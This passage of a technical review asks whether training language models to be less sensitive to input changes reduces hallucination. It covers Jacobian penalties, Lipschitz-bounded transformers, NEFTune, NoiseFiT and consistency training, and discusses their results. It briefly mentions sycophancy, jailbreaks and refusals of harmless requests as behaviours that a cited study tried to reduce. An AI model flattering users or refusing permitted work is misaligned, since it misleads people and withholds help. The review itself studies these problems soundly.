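Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, estimate the norm much more cheaply for image classifiers. They draw a random direction $v$ of length 1 in the space of the $C$ logits and differentiate $v \cdot z$ with respect to the input, which takes a single pass. On average over directions,

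$$\lVert J \rVert_F^2 = C\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert v^\top J \rVert^2\right]$$

The first toy Jacobian in this report had rows $(3, 0)$ and $(4, 5)$ and a squared norm of 50. The direction $(1, 0)$ gives an estimate of $2 \times 9 = 18$, and $(0, 1)$ gives $2 \times 41 = 82$. A single random direction can give anything from 10 to 90, but the average over directions is exactly 50. Because training also averages over many images, one direction per image worked almost as well as the exact norm. It increased the compute needed for training by a factor of about 1.3, or 2 in the worst case the team observed.

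These are the results for a small network trained on all the MNIST digits:

| Training method | Jacobian norm | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 32.9 | 98.9% |
| Dropout | 21.5 | 98.6% |
| Weight decay | 4.6 | 99.2% |
| Jacobian penalty | 1.1 | 99.0% |

Penalizing the Jacobian norm made it 30 times smaller and the network much more robust to random noise and deliberate attacks, but accuracy on unaltered images, already 99%, hardly changed. With only ten training images per digit, the penalty raised accuracy from 83.3% to 84.5%, about as much as weight decay did (84.3%). Lowering the norm therefore improves accuracy less than the correlation between Jacobian norms and test error across image classifiers suggests.

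An earlier paper, *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017), also used random projections and found that penalising the Jacobian of the logits worked somewhat better than penalising the Jacobian of the probabilities. This is probably because a network can shrink the Jacobian of its probabilities just by becoming more confident.

A recent variant penalises the Jacobian layer by layer. *DREG* (Martnishn, 2026) compared this penalty with other regularisers in 960 training runs on eight vision and language datasets. Models trained with it had the highest overall accuracy but ranked second in robustness to noise, behind those trained with spectral normalisation, which limits the size of the weight matrices. The study did not measure hallucination in generated text.

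### Transformers with an enforced Lipschitz bound

Penalizing the Jacobian norm during training lowers it at the training examples but doesn't guarantee that it will be low for other inputs. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) instead built transformers whose sensitivity has a known upper limit for every input.

This required changes to the architecture as well as the training. In a standard transformer, each block adds its output to its input. Even if the block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, and 12 such steps could multiply a disturbance by 4,096. The team replaced the sum with a weighted average,

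$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{block}(x)$$

where $N$ is the number of layers. This keeps the constant at 1 if the block's own constant is at most 1. They also scaled down the dot products in attention, removed layer normalisation, and limited the size of the weight matrices after every training step.

They trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text. Accuracy here is the share of held-out tokens that the model's top prediction matches.

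| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard baseline | none | 39.4% | 3.280 |
| Tightest weight limit | 10 | 21.2% | 5.047 |
| Looser weight limit | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 3.567 |
| Loosest weight limit | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 3.280 |

With a loss of 5.047, the model with a bound of 10 was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 156 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 for the baseline. The last model matched the baseline but needed four times as much training text.

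The bound of $10^{264}$ is a worst-case limit built up layer by layer, not a measured sensitivity. On one large batch of text, the largest internal activation in that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, so the model may be far less sensitive than its bound suggests. The results show that guaranteeing a small bound with current methods lowers accuracy, but not that an accurate model must be extremely sensitive. In theory, a correct model needs only some sensitivity between prompts with different answers.

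Tight bounds on sensitivity hurt performance less in small models. A 2-million-parameter transformer trained on Shakespeare reached a loss of 1.29 with a bound below 2, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline that may not have been well tuned. Of two image classifiers with equal accuracy, about 45%, the one with a bound of 15.2 kept more of its accuracy under attack than the one with a bound of 7,618.8. This is good evidence that limiting sensitivity can make answers harder to change at equal capability. But because the classifiers were matched for accuracy, the comparison can't show whether lower sensitivity makes answers more accurate.

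The paper's main results do not include factual accuracy, and next-token accuracy is a poor substitute because it also rewards predicting common falsehoods.

A small Lipschitz bound also does not necessarily mean a better model. Newhouse and colleagues cite an earlier observation that dividing a classifier's logits by its Lipschitz constant makes that constant 1. The division does not change which answer scores highest, so a language model rescaled this way would hallucinate exactly as often as before under greedy decoding.

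### NEFTune and longer answers

Training on noisy inputs can have a similar effect to a Jacobian penalty. If a model fits its training data closely and the loss is the squared error, adding noise of small variance $\sigma^2$ to the input gives an average loss of about

$$\lVert f(x) - y \rVert^2 + \sigma^2 \lVert J \rVert_F^2$$

so $\sigma^2$ plays the role of $\lambda$. Language models use a different loss, which makes this only a rough guide.

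In *NEFTune*, Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023) added random noise to embeddings during instruction fine-tuning, which trains a model on example requests and responses. They scaled the noise to a total length of about $\alpha/\sqrt{3}$, or 2.9 when $\alpha = 5$, however many tokens the text had. In the 5,200 training examples they checked, the noise levels they used never moved an embedding closer to a different token than to its own.

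AlpacaEval measures answer quality by having GPT-4 compare a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred LLaMA-2-7B's answers after fine-tuning on each of four datasets, first without and then with noise.

| Fine-tuning data | Win rate | Average answer length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.8% → 64.7% | 375 → 1,062 |
| Evol-Instruct | 70.3% → 79.6% | 864 → 1,404 |
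| ShareGPT | 68.7% → 76.3% | 1,011 → 1,497 |
| OpenPlatypus | 62.0% → 70.6% | 1,101 → 1,694 |

Longer answers explain part of the gain but probably not all of it. With LLaMA-1, forcing the ordinary Alpaca model to write at least 250 tokens raised its win rate from 32.4% to 38.6%, and asking it for long, comprehensive answers raised it to 48.0%. The version trained with noise reached 62.0%. GPT-4's ratings may also be too favorable to the noise-trained model. When members of the research team compared 140 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them, they preferred the noise-trained model in 74.6% of the pairs that weren't ties, while GPT-4's figure for the same pairs was 92.8%.

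Scores on factual and reasoning benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA, stayed about the same with NEFTune. Both of these tests were multiple-choice, so they don't measure how many false statements appear in the longer answers that NEFTune models write. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being false, an answer with four claims has a 19% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with twelve has a 46% chance. NEFTune could therefore leave a model's knowledge unchanged and still cause users to see more false statements.

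Jain and colleagues attribute the gains to less overfitting. The noise-trained model fitted its training data less closely but had a slightly lower loss on a different instruction dataset. They analysed answer lengths and embeddings but did not test whether the trained model's output had become less sensitive to noise. No one appears to have replicated the TruthfulQA result. *Beyond Fine-tuning* (2024) tried NEFTune on clinical tasks and preferred $\alpha = 5$, but its printed formula takes the square root of $\alpha$. If the code did the same, the noise was less than half as large as in the original method.

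### NoiseFiT and hallucination rates

Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, come closest to testing whether less sensitive models hallucinate less. Their method, NoiseFiT, adds noise to the hidden states of selected layers and trains the model with three losses:

$$L = 0.5\,L_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{soft}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{consistency}}$$

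The first term is the usual loss without noise. The second penalises the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without noise, and the third penalises the divergence between two noisy runs. For small noise, the last two terms directly penalise local sensitivity.

NoiseFiT also multiplies the noise by $e^{H}$, where $H$ is the average entropy of the model's predictions. This factor is 1 when the model is certain and 10 when it is choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Training therefore disturbs confident predictions least, even when they are wrong.

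The team trained five models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 832 simple questions and answers that Grok 3 had written. Grok 3 also judged the models' responses to 208 similar test prompts. For Mistral-7B, the score rose from 93.3% to 100.0% on the causes of diseases and from 81.2% to 88.2% on scientific discoveries. The trained model scored below the base model on animals and the subjects of paintings. The 208 prompts cover 17 categories, an average of about 12 per category, so one response can change a typical category's score by roughly 8 points.

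The more useful comparison is with a model fine-tuned on the same questions without noise, because the questions themselves may help. The team made this comparison on standard benchmarks. Of the 20 noise settings tested on Mistral-7B, three beat ordinary fine-tuning on MMLU-Pro, one tied and 16 did worse, though none by more than about a point. General capability therefore stayed roughly equal, as a fair test requires. But with so many settings, some will do well on any benchmark by chance, and the paper's claim of consistent improvement is too strong.

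Khadangi and colleagues chose which layers to add noise to by measuring how far the noise moved each layer's hidden states. They do not report in their main results whether this movement shrank after training, or whether the models' answers became shorter or included more refusals. So even if hallucination fell, we can't tell whether lower sensitivity was the reason.

### Rewarding consistent answers

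Consistency training tries to make a model give the same answer to different versions of a question. It targets brittleness directly, but the most consistent answer may be wrong.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly under 80% of wordings and the other 40 correctly under only 20%. Whenever it gets a particular question wrong, it gives the same wrong answer. Its average accuracy is 56%. If training makes it always give its most common answer to each question, its accuracy rises to 60% and its answers no longer change with the wording. But it now gets 40 questions wrong under every wording, so rewording the questions can no longer reveal these errors.

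Adding a reward for correct answers addresses this problem. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewarded a model that answers from retrieved documents both for giving similar answers to paraphrased questions and for accuracy. Consistency and accuracy both rose, but the accuracy reward alone could explain the gain in accuracy.

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, damaged the instructions in their training data by deleting, shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling words. The table gives accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks.

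| Model and fine-tuning data | Original test instructions | Damaged test instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, not fine-tuned | 66.7% | 54.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, clean instructions | 66.8% | 50.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, half of them damaged | 67.0% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, not fine-tuned | 64.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, clean instructions | 63.0% | 56.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, half of them damaged | 62.7% | 56.7% |

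Ordinary fine-tuning made Qwen more brittle, and training on damaged instructions prevented this. Training on them made almost no difference for Llama. Accuracy on the original test instructions hardly changed for either model, so the benefit was in robustness.

Training for consistent outputs may also work better than training for consistent internal activations. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared the two as defences against irrelevant cues in prompts, such as those that lead a model to agree with a user's mistake. Training for consistent outputs protected better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules, but training for consistent activations barely changed how often the model refused harmless requests. The study offers no direct evidence about false answers to ordinary questions.

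*Hallucination-R1* (2026) focuses on questions that a model answers correctly in their original wording but incorrectly after a paraphrase. Consistency training has the best chance of fixing these errors because the model can already produce the right answer. The paper's focus excludes questions that a model gets wrong every time.

### Flattening the loss surface

Sharpness-aware minimisation makes the loss less sensitive to changes in the model's parameters, not its input. *Bi-LoRA* (2025), which adapts it to fine-tuning large models, gives the objective as

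$$\min_W \max_{\lVert \varepsilon \rVert \le \rho} L(W + \varepsilon)$$

Each training step first moves the weights $W$ a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights.

Making a model less sensitive to changes in its weights can indirectly affect its sensitivity to input. If a network computes $u(wx)$, its sensitivity to the first weight, $w$, is $ux$, where $u$ is the slope of the layer above. Training that reduces this sensitivity may therefore reduce $u$, which flattens the mapping from input to output. Newhouse and colleagues note this connection, but it doesn't ensure that a flatter loss surface gives a flatter mapping.

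Language-model researchers have mostly used sharpness-aware minimization to improve general performance. *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies it to Llama-3.2-3B and evaluates the model on downstream tasks. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) uses it in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, to improve reasoning. *Flat-RLVR* claims to be the first paper to use the method in post-training, which can only be true if "post-training" excludes the kind of fine-tuning done on Llama-3.2-3B.

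### The missing experiment

No published study appears to report both a language model's Jacobian norm and its hallucination rate before and after training to reduce sensitivity. NoiseFiT comes closest, since it penalises sensitivity and tests for false answers, but it doesn't establish that lower sensitivity caused any change in false answers.

The computation required is no longer a good reason for this gap. Zeng and colleagues call full step-by-step Jacobians intractable for large models, but a random projection can estimate the norm for a single prediction without building the matrix. Jaca and colleagues looked inside a language model by recording its activations during an ordinary run and computing Jacobians for one part of a layer at a time.

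Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning copies of one model on the same data with different values of $\lambda$. They would measure the Jacobian norm on new questions, adjusting for the scale of the logits so that shrinking them did not count as an improvement. They would then compare copies with similar general ability, answer lengths and refusal rates, using a judge model to label the answers and counting stable and unstable errors separately. If flatness helps a model find the truth, some consistently wrong answers should become correct. If it only makes answers steadier, unstable errors should become rarer while stable errors remain or increase.
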